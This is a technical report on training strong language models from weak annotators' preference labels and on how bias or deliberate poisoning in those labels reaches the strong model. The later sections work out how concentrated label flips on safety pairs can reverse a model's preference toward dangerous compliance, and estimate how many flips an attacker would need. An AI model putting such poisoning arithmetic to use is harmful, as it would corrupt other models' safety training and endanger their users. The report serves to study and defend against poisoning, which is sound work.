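# How biased or poisoned weak annotators pass preference errors to stronger language models

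## How a weak model labels preferences for a strong one

Preference alignment trains a language model to give the responses people prefer, after pretraining has taught it to predict text. It usually relies on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Human judgement is the expensive part, because a language model can generate the responses for almost nothing. One way to save money is to pay for human labels on a fraction of the pairs, train a small language model on that fraction, and have it label the rest. A larger model then trains on the small model's labels.

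The smaller model is the weak annotator, and the larger one is the strong model. The human-labelled set contains the pairs that humans labelled, and the weakly labelled set contains the pairs that the annotator labelled. The strong model never trains on the human-labelled set and learns about human preferences only through the annotator, but a bias or mistake in that set can still reach it through the annotator's labels.

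### Where the idea came from

Training strong models on weak models' labels began mainly as a way to study supervision, with cost a secondary concern. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As an analogy, they used a small model in place of the human and trained large models from the GPT-4 family on its labels. The large models consistently outperformed their supervisor, which the team called weak-to-strong generalisation. They explained that a large pretrained model already represents most of what the task needs, so the weak labels only have to draw it out. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) described the mechanism more precisely, saying that the strong model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

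The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues measured the "performance gap recovered", which is the student's improvement over its weak supervisor as a share of the improvement it would show if trained on correct labels. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, the figure was about half on standard language benchmarks. The original method did worst on preference labelling, the use that matters here, usually recovering about 10% of the gap when the student predicted which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred.

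Researchers have since found much better methods for particular pairs of models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on a chat preference dataset, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning earlier methods. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

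Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, note that human annotation takes a lot of labour, while annotation by a model such as GPT-4 takes a lot of computation and prompt-writing. The practical reason to use weak labels is that a task-specific model with 125 million parameters needs little labour or computation. But its labels may be unreliable, and Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that the strong model may inherit or amplify errors that the weak model cannot detect.

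### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses and a label that marks one as better. The one marked better is the chosen response, $y^+$, and the other is the rejected response, $y^-$. In HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset used throughout this literature, crowd workers picked the response they found more helpful or more harmless.

A reward model turns labels like these into a scoring rule. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to choices:

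$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

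To fit the scores, training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss is computed without checking the label, so if a crowd worker clicked the wrong response, training raises that response's score instead.

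### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to align a model using labels, has three phases. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the language model to reproduce good responses. A reward model then learns from preference pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning raises the reward of the language model's responses, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its SFT version, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

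Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to response $y$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the language model $\pi_\theta$ itself:

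$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model. Each DPO step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, hardest on pairs whose implicit rewards contradict the label. This is sensible if the labels are right, but a model that already ranks a mislabeled pair correctly gets an especially hard push in the wrong direction.

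### The three stages

With these pieces the whole pipeline is short:

1. Train the weak annotator on the human-labelled set.
2. Have the annotator score both responses in every remaining pair. The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on the chosen responses, then run DPO on the full weakly labelled set.

The third stage uses the annotator's labels twice. They determine which responses the strong model imitates during SFT, and then which response in each pair DPO favors. Since the SFT model also serves as the DPO reference, a mislabelled pair affects both the starting point and the direction of DPO training.

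Tao and Li's version of the pipeline is now called WS-DPO. The annotator remains an ordinary text-generating model, trained with SFT and then DPO on the human-labelled set. It scores each response by its own implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi_w$ is the annotator after DPO and $\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}$ is the annotator before it. Every pair counts equally in the strong model's training, however small the difference between the two scores.

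In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) replaced the annotator's last layer with one that outputs a single score, $\pi_w(x,y)$, instead of text, and trained the whole network on the Bradley-Terry loss. They argue that an implicit reward is an indirect way to compare two responses, and that DPO ties the annotator to a reference model with no benefit for this task. The scalar version took about half as long to train as an annotator that went through SFT and DPO (2,450 seconds against 4,978), and it agreed with the human labels more often.

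The other change is the confidence weight that gives their method, CW-DPO, its name:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\pi_w(x,y^+) - \pi_w(x,y^-)) - 0.5\big)$$

CW-DPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $C$. Because $y^+$ is defined as the higher-scoring response, the gap is never negative and $C$ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the annotator scores response A at 2.3 and response B at 1.3, so it labels A as chosen. The gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731, and the weight is $C = 2(0.731 - 0.5) = 0.462$. This equals the annotator's estimated probability that A is better minus its estimated probability that B is better, 0.731 minus 0.269. At the start of DPO the strong model is identical to its reference, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the ordinary loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. CW-DPO multiplies this loss by $C$, which reduces it to 0.320. A gap of 0.1 would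 give a weight of 0.05, and a gap of 3 would give a weight of 0.905.

Now suppose B was the better answer. If WS-DPO's annotator also preferred A, WS-DPO would train the strong model towards A at full strength, while CW-DPO would do so at 46% of full strength. The weight can reduce the effect of a wrong label but cannot reverse it, and it only helps if wrong labels tend to come with small gaps, which has to be tested.

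*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes WSPO, a similarly named but different method. It trains the strong model to reproduce how alignment changed a weak model's output probabilities, and uses none of the weak model's labels.

### Results without deliberate corruption

Afzali and colleagues evaluate their models by gold reward accuracy (GRA). For each test prompt, the aligned model and its SFT version, from before any preference training, each write a response. A separate, pretrained "gold" reward model, which only approximates human judgement, scores both. GRA is the percentage of prompts on which the aligned model's response gets the higher score, so 50% means no net improvement. GRA ignores the size of the difference. In their examples, a response about keeping a nature journal that wins by 15.44 to −7.88 counts the same as one about leaving cookies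 for Santa that wins by 7.66 to 1.28.

CW-DPO is attractive because of how it compares with ordinary DPO trained on human labels for every pair. CW-DPO used human labels for only 30% of the pairs, and its strong model trained only on the other 70%, which the annotator labeled. Afzali and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 annotator with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong model with 7 billion, then older OPT models with 125 million and 1.3 billion. "Harmless" and "Helpful" are the two halves of HH-RLHF, and TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries.

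| GRA (%) | Qwen, DPO on all human labels | Qwen, CW-DPO with 30% | OPT, DPO on all human labels | OPT, CW-DPO with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 65.7 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| Helpful | 58.5 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF, both halves | 72.7 | 75.2 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
| TL;DR | 63.4 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 65.1 | 70.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

CW-DPO scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Much of its lead in the Qwen average (70.6 against 65.1) comes from the Helpful data, where the difference is 12.3 points. The difference averages about 3 points across the other three rows.

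The exact form of the weight also seems to matter. Afzali and colleagues replaced it with the plain Bradley-Terry probability, which runs from 0.5 to 1, so a pair the annotator cannot tell apart still gets half weight. Qwen's average GRA on the three HH-RLHF rows fell from 72.7 to 69.4.

These margins are rough, partly because each figure comes from a single training run. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO on human labels scores 61.8 in one of the paper's experiments and 71.1 in another with apparently the same set-up. That 9.3-point gap is larger than CW-DPO's average advantage of 5.5 points. GRA also compares each model with its own SFT version, and those versions differ because one imitated responses that people chose and the other imitated responses that the annotator chose. A higher GRA therefore means a larger improvement over the SFT version, which does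 not necessarily mean a better model. Afzali and colleagues also compared the two aligned Qwen models directly, using the gold rewards of their responses to the same prompts, and CW-DPO won more than half the time on all four datasets.

Tao and Li had already found something similar without any weighting. They report average gold reward instead of GRA, so their numbers can't be compared directly with those in the table. A 1.3-billion-parameter strong model averaged 4.84 when trained on labels from a 125-million-parameter annotator and 4.63 when trained on human labels for the same pairs. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, which is better evidence of a tie than of a win for the weak labels. When GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts for each of five strong models, each kind of training also won about half the time. Replacing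 the annotator with one of 1.3 billion or 8 billion parameters made little difference.

A tie is enough to make the method economical. But in all these experiments, the human-labelled set was an untampered random sample of the data the annotator went on to label.

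## How often weak annotators and humans disagree on clean data

A weak annotator makes mistakes even when trained on clean labels. Bias and poisoning add to these mistakes, so the error rate on clean data is the baseline for the rest of this report.

The usual measure is the disagreement rate, the share of pairs on which the annotator and the human label choose different responses. To compute it, researchers start with a dataset in which humans have labelled every pair. They train the annotator on part of it and hide the remaining labels. The annotator then scores both responses in each remaining pair, and the researchers compare its choices with the hidden labels. If $y^h$ is the response the human chose, $y^o$ is the other one and $r_w$ is the annotator's score, the rate over $N$ pairs is

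$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r_w(x_i,y_i^h) < r_w(x_i,y_i^o)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Most papers report the complement, $1-d$, and call it accuracy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also count a tie as half a correct answer. "Agreement" is a better word than "accuracy" here, because the human label may itself be wrong.

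### Agreement depends on how the annotator learned

Afzali and colleagues trained small annotators in three ways and compared their choices with the hidden human labels. Guessing would give 50%.

| Agreement with human labels (%) | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, Harmless | 55.2 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| OPT-125M, Helpful | 54.1 | 55.4 | 64.2 |
| OPT-125M, both halves | 50.8 | 52.1 | 63.8 |
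| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Harmless | 56.1 | 57.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Helpful | 55.2 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, both halves | 51.4 | 52.6 | 63.2 |

The Bradley-Terry annotators agreed with humans on 63.1% to 69.1% of pairs, so they disagreed on roughly 31% to 37%. With DPO alone, agreement was 50.8% to 56.1%, and on the combined data it was hardly better than guessing.

Larger annotators agree with humans slightly more often. Qwen's average agreement rose from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion, in a comparison that included TL;DR. More human labels also help, up to a point. OPT's average rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the data to 64.8% with three tenths, then stayed about the same with half. Figures for apparently identical set-ups differ by up to two points between the paper's experiments, so small differences mean little.

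Razin and colleagues offer one explanation for the weakness of the DPO annotators. They compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model, data and loss. One adds a scoring layer, like the Bradley-Terry annotator, and the other uses DPO's implicit reward. The scoring layer works from the model's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward depends more on the exact words. Training that raises the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In their experiments, implicit rewards ranked paraphrased and translated responses less accurately than the scoring layer did, and often ordinary test responses too.

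How Afzali and colleagues infer preferences from these annotators may also matter. As they describe it, their rule picks the response to which the annotator assigns the higher raw probability, without dividing by the reference model's probability. If they did use that rule, low agreement would be expected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) presents evidence that DPO rarely changes which of two responses is more probable under a model, even when the wrong one is more probable at the start.

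Tao and Li got 60.6% agreement from an OPT-125M annotator that they trained with SFT and then DPO. Afzali and colleagues got 52.1% when they re-ran the experiment with the same kind of model on the combined data. The two teams used different training settings and data splits, and neither explains the gap.

### The human labels are an unreliable reference

A disagreement rate of 35% is close to the rate at which people disagree with each other on this data. HH-RLHF comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). When these researchers judged about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time, although the dataset already left out pairs where the worker's preference was at the weakest level. The sample was probably harder than average, since their preference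 model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Their largest preference model, trained on the crowd workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did.

A rough calculation shows how far noisy labels can hold agreement down. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and researchers and crowd workers each find it with probability $q$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

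$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives $q \approx 0.755$. A perfect annotator would then agree with the crowd workers on only about 76% of pairs. An annotator that agreed with them on 63.8%, like OPT on the combined data, would be right on about 77%.

That last figure is probably too generous, because the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A weak annotator trained on the workers' labels can learn the same preference. It then agrees with them on pairs where both are wrong, and the disagreement rate doesn't count those errors.

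People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Collecting more ratings would not necessarily remove such an error, because it shifts scores in one direction. The raters scored single items, so the effect may differ in size when people choose between two responses.

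Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked and what data they judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed with each other on 61.65% of judgements when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly selected samples from a different dataset. A 35% disagreement rate would be much more concerning on the *TaP* dataset than on HH-RLHF.

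Several teams have looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge each pair four times and reported a lot of noise, including wrong labels and pairs so close that GPT-4's judgments split evenly. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used error-finding software that flagged 38.97% of the individual responses in the dataset. This figure is not comparable with a disagreement rate, which counts pairs, because a good response can lose to a better one without any labelling mistake.

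GPT-4 and error-finding software make mistakes too, so a disputed label isn't necessarily wrong. A stronger test is to reverse the disputed labels and train on the result. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that the model contradicted. DPO on the altered labels produced a better model than DPO on the originals. Part of the gain may have come from making the labels more consistent with each other, but the gain would be hard to explain if most of the reversals had been mistakes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) did something similar with the 10% of pairs where reward models gave the human's choice the least support. It judged most of those labels incorrect and found that reversing them helped.

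### What the disagreements look like

Tao and Li found that their weak annotator matched the human labels on 60.6% of the weakly labelled set and contradicted them on the other 39.4%. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter strong model on all of the annotator's labels, then repeated the training twice, once with only the matching pairs and once with only the mismatching pairs, where every label was the opposite of the human one.

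The average gold reward was 4.84 when training on all pairs, 4.78 when training only on pairs where the weak annotator agreed with the human label, and 4.01 when training only on pairs where they disagreed. Results varied between random splits of the data with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so removing every label that contradicted a human made no measurable difference. However, this also removed more than a third of the training data.

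When the annotator and the human disagreed, the annotator's choice had the higher gold reward in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 46%. For example, when someone asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the annotator chose a response that suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, which the gold model scored at 6.82. The human chose one that only asked whether the person meant health benefits or nutrients, which scored 3.25. The human's and the annotator's labels differ only on these mismatches, and neither set is much better there. This helps explain why Tao and Li found such similar results from training on each.

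They also conclude that disagreement is concentrated in pairs of similar quality. When the annotator and humans agreed, the chosen response's gold reward was on average 2.27 higher than the rejected one's. When they disagreed, the annotator's choice averaged 0.36 lower than the other response. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average near zero can also come from large differences in both directions, and the vegetable pair has a difference of 3.57.

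A test with GPT-4 supports the conclusion more directly. Tao and Li took 100 matches and 100 mismatches, asked GPT-4 ten times per pair which response was better, and measured how often it gave its more common answer. This share averaged 0.84 on matches and 0.66 on mismatches. Random answers would average 0.62, because one response usually gets more than half of ten random choices. So GPT-4 was not far from guessing on a typical mismatch. For a question about why anyone would wear a life jacket for snorkelling, it chose each response five times.

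According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, another popular preference dataset. In one example from Afzali and colleagues, the weak annotator and the human disagree about two responses that both read "You're welcome," so neither label could be wrong in any useful sense. The annotator also sometimes contradicts the human with almost complete confidence.

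### Why labels that contradict humans still helped

The strangest of these results is that a model trained only on labels opposite to the human ones still ended at 4.01, which is 1.79 points above its starting point.

Some of this gain may come from the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO, because Tao and Li compare the trained model with a pretrained model that had no fine-tuning and scored about 2.2. In the mismatches, the annotator's chosen responses had an average gold reward of 5.17, so imitating them could improve an untuned model even if they were the worse response in each pair. Tao and Li give no score for the strong model after supervised fine-tuning alone, which would show how much of the gain came from imitation. They report that leaving out this stage lowered the result on the full weakly labelled set from 4.84 to 3.83.

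But imitation can't be the whole explanation. In a control experiment, Tao and Li reversed the human labels on a random 39.4% of the pairs instead of the 39.4% where the annotator disagreed with them. They then trained the strong model on the same three kinds of subset.

| Average gold reward of the strong model | Annotator's own disagreements | Random reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, 39.4% contradicting the human label | 4.84 | 3.91 |
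| Only pairs that match the human label | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that contradict the human label | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Training only on random reversals left the model 0.69 points below the untuned one. In the bottom row, both training sets have the same number of pairs and every label is the opposite of the human's, but the results differ by almost 2.5 points. A random sample includes many pairs in which one response is plainly better. Across the whole dataset, the human's choice has a gold reward 1.52 higher on average, so reversing labels at random trains the model towards clearly worse responses. The annotator's disagreements did much less harm because its choices were only 0.36 worse on average.

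The top row matters most for judging a weak annotator. Both sets of labels have a disagreement rate of 39.4%, yet the strong models trained on them are 0.93 points apart. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to harm unless we also know which pairs are affected. A small rise above the clean baseline, such as from poisoning, could do more damage than all the ordinary disagreements if it falls on pairs where one response is clearly harmful.

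## How label errors pass into the strong model

Two human-labelled sets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different strong models, depending on whether the errors are scattered over all the pairs or concentrated on one recognisable kind of pair. A short derivation shows why, under the idealised assumption that the weak annotator has unlimited data and learns exactly how often the labels favour each response.

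### Random noise shrinks a preference, but concentrated errors can reverse it

Let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers the better of two responses, and let $e$ be the probability that the label then flips, whatever the pair contains. The better response ends up marked as chosen if the person preferred it and the label stayed put, or if the person preferred the other one and the label flipped:

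$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$ this comes to 0.68, so most labels still favour the better response. Subtracting one half shows when that holds:

$$e + (1-2e)\,p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $1-2e$ is positive and the better response stays ahead. But its lead over an even split shrinks, from 30 points to 18 in this example. This matters when data are limited, because it would take nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure which response is ahead.

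Now suppose that 20% of the pairs concern safety. In each of them one response helps with something dangerous and the other, better one declines. Suppose also that 60% of the labels on these pairs flip, while all the other labels stay intact. Only 12% of the labels in the whole set have flipped, but on the safety pairs $e$ is 0.6, and the share of labels favouring the better response falls from 0.8 to

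$$0.6 + (1 - 1.2) \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

Most labels on safety pairs now favour the dangerous response. If the same number of flips, 12% of all labels, had been spread at random over the whole set, the share of correct labels would have been 0.728 for every type of pair.

Reversing a preference requires flipping the labels on just over half the pairs of the affected kind, however rare that kind is. If safety pairs made up 2% of the data, flipping slightly more than 1% of all labels would reverse the preference. An attacker who knows which response is better needs fewer flips, because they can skip labels that already favour the dangerous response. With $p = 0.8$, the attacker would have to flip labels on just over 30% of the safety pairs, or about 6% of the whole set if safety pairs make up a fifth of it.

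With 60% of labels flipped, the pairs that people agree on most end up furthest on the wrong side of 0.5. A near-tie with $p = 0.55$ falls to 0.49, while a pair on which 95% of people agree falls to 0.41.

### What choosing a single winner does

The strong model gets only one label per pair, so the annotator does not pass these proportions on. In the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 0.68 corresponds to a score gap of 0.75 in favour of the better response, and a share of 0.44 to a gap of 0.24 in favour of the worse one. WS-DPO uses only the sign of the gap. An annotator that has learned 0.68 therefore labels all such pairs correctly, and one that has learned 0.44 labels them all wrongly.

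The table shows this for a dataset in which $p$ is 0.8 on every pair. The last column gives the disagreement rate researchers would measure by checking the annotator against held-out human labels with the same errors.

| Flips in the human-labelled set | Human labels flipped | Annotator's labels that are wrong | Measured disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Random | 20% | 0% | 32% |
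| Random | 12% | 0% | 27.2% |
| Safety pairs only | 12% | 20% | 24.8% |

Choosing a winner removes the random noise completely but raises the error rate on safety pairs from 60% to 100%. The disagreement rate doesn't help detect this, because it is higher in both random cases, where every label the annotator produces is right, than in the case where the annotator gets every safety pair wrong.

Real annotators don't recover the majority preference on every pair, since they disagree with humans on about a third of pairs even when nobody has tampered with the data. They also have to recognise the affected kind of pair before they can learn a separate rule for it. An annotator that couldn't tell safety pairs from the rest would learn the pooled share, 0.728, and label everything correctly. A less capable annotator may therefore avoid a systematic error that a more capable one would learn and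 reproduce.

### Why random noise did more harm in Tao and Li's control experiment

Tao and Li seem to have found that randomly flipping human labels did much more harm than using an annotator that disagreed with those labels equally often.

One reason is that the noise entered at different stages. In the derivation, random flips affect the human-labelled set, and the annotator averages them out before it labels anything. Tao and Li put their random flips directly into the strong model's training data, too late for an annotator to remove them.

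The other reason is that the annotator's disagreements fell mostly on near-ties, and Tao and Li's averages give a rough idea of how much that matters. Flipping 39.4% of the human labels at random should reduce the chosen responses' average lead in gold reward from 1.52 to

$$(0.606 - 0.394) \times 1.52 \approx 0.32$$

Under the annotator's labels the lead was 1.23, about four times as large.

A systematic error isn't necessarily worse than a random one. An annotator that consistently picks the worse of two nearly identical responses does little damage. The errors in the safety example are dangerous because they are consistent and occur where the two responses differ greatly.

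### Two ways into the strong model

A wrong label first affects the strong model during supervised fine-tuning. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, which omits the rejected response, so the damage depends on how bad the chosen response is in itself. Swapping two good responses does almost no harm, but if the chosen response gives dangerous instructions, the model is trained to write them.

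In Tao and Li's data, imitating the annotator's chosen responses did little harm. Those responses had an average gold reward of 5.63, close to the 5.77 of the responses humans chose. Randomly flipping human labels at the same disagreement rate would have lowered the average to about 5.16. Leaving out supervised fine-tuning lowered the strong model's gold reward by 1.01 points with the annotator's labels and 0.86 with human labels, so imitation helped about as much with either source.

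Confidence weighting does not stop label errors from passing through imitation. Afzali and colleagues apply the weight only to the preference loss, so the strong model is still trained to imitate a response that was preferred by a very small margin.

Their main measure, GRA, can also miss the damage because both models it compares went through the same imitation stage. If that stage introduced a bad habit and DPO didn't change it, both models would have the habit and its effect on GRA would roughly cancel out.

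The second route is the preference loss, which starts from the fine-tuned model. When the model that generated the data isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting the reference model to the preferred responses so that it more closely resembles that model. With wrong labels, this moves the reference towards the wrong responses. DPO measures implicit rewards relative to the reference, so every response starts with a reward of zero, regardless of how fine-tuning changed its probability. If fine-tuning has doubled the probability of a dangerous response, DPO starts from the doubled probability, and a wrong label raises it further.

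### The DPO gradient on a wrong label

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how hard each pair pushes on the model. Writing $\hat r$ for the strong model's implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)\Big]$$

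The second factor in the expectation gives the direction of the update, and the sigmoid sets its strength. When the model's implicit rewards for the two responses differ by a wide margin, the strength is close to 0 if they agree with the label and close to 1 if they contradict it.

Suppose someone asks about mixing bleach and ammonia. One response explains how to do it, and the other warns that the gas is toxic. The strong model has already learned from other examples to favour the warning, and gives it an implicit reward 2 points higher. If the label also favours the warning, the update has strength $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ and the pair hardly changes the model. If the annotator has marked the instructions as chosen, the strength is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. Because the model already favours the warning, the wrong label produces an update more than seven times as strong as the correct label would.

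However, Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version that doesn't weight pairs this way could make the language model degenerate.

At the start of DPO, every label pushes the model with a strength of 0.5, whether it is right or wrong. Wrong labels gain influence as the model improves. Suppose 12 of 100 similar pairs have wrong labels, and the model has come to favour the better response by 2 points on each pair. The 88 right labels then push with a total strength of 10.5 and the 12 wrong ones with 10.6, so its preference stops growing at about 2 points. Scattered wrong labels therefore limit how strongly the model prefers the better response, but they don't reverse its preference.

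If the annotator mislabels every pair of a certain kind, there are no correct labels of that kind to counteract the errors. The model's preference for the worse response can then keep growing until training ends, unless what it learns from other pairs limits it. Robust DPO (rDPO), a variant that corrects the loss for flipped labels, assumes a single flip rate for the whole dataset, which Afzali and colleagues set to 0.1. That assumption suits random noise better than errors concentrated on one kind of pair.

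### Which errors a student inherits

Training on a wrong label doesn't guarantee that the strong model will end up agreeing with it. Other preference pairs also affect what the model learns, and some patterns of error are hard for a given model to reproduce. The theory of weak-to-strong generalisation formalises this for much simpler models, where a "student" stands for the strong model and a "supervisor" for the annotator.

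Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number and minimise squared error. Let $f$ be the true function, $g$ the supervisor's and $s$ the function that the student learns from the supervisor's labels, and let $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ be the average squared difference over all inputs. They proved that

$$\lVert s - f \rVert^2 \le \lVert g - f \rVert^2 - \lVert s - g \rVert^2$$

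The misfit is the error that remains after the student is trained to match the supervisor's labels. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount, so a larger misfit means a larger guaranteed improvement.

The student picks $s$, the function in its class nearest to $g$. The proof requires the class to contain the true function $f$ and to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two members. The lines from $s$ to $g$ and from $s$ to $f$ then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Training only a model's last linear layer gives a convex class. If the class only comes close to containing $f$, or the student sees a limited number of labels, the bound gains extra error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the data grow.

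Li and Cai turn the bound into an exact decomposition for students that fit a linear function by least squares. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part that it can't, $e_{\perp}$. Then

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\perp} \rVert^2$$

$$\text{student's error} = A + \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2$$

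where $A$ is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of $e_{\parallel}$ and filters out all of $e_{\perp}$. It beats the supervisor only if what it filters out is larger than $A$.

If a student model scores responses using a few features, including length, and its supervisor overrates long responses, the student will learn to overrate them too. The supervisor's scores may also vary with quirks of wording that are unrelated to the student's features. The student cannot fit this variation, and it averages out.

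In Li and Cai's example, $A$ is 2 and the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, split into components of 4 and 1. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its error is $2 + 1 = 3$, which is lower than the supervisors'. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is $2 + 4 = 6$, which is higher, even though the supervisors are just as accurate as before. More generally, with a single supervisor whose squared error is 5, this student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7.

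Li and Cai also simulated supervisors and compared each one's accuracy with its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. Choosing the most accurate supervisor is an unreliable way to get the best student. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data alone cannot always determine which supervisor to choose, which is one reason to hold back some clean labels.

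A supervisor's error can even help the student if it compensates for a flaw in the student's own training. In Li and Cai's example, a student learns only half of whatever number its supervisor supplies. If the true value is 1, the student learns 0.5 from a perfect supervisor, but learns the correct value from one that wrongly supplies 2.

The theory suggests that a more flexible student is not necessarily safer. A student that could represent every possible function would have $A = 0$ and would copy the supervisor exactly, errors included. A large language model probably has a very good representation of the difference between complying with a dangerous request and declining it. By analogy, the strong model would inherit an error like an annotator's consistent preference for compliance, but might filter out haphazard mistakes.

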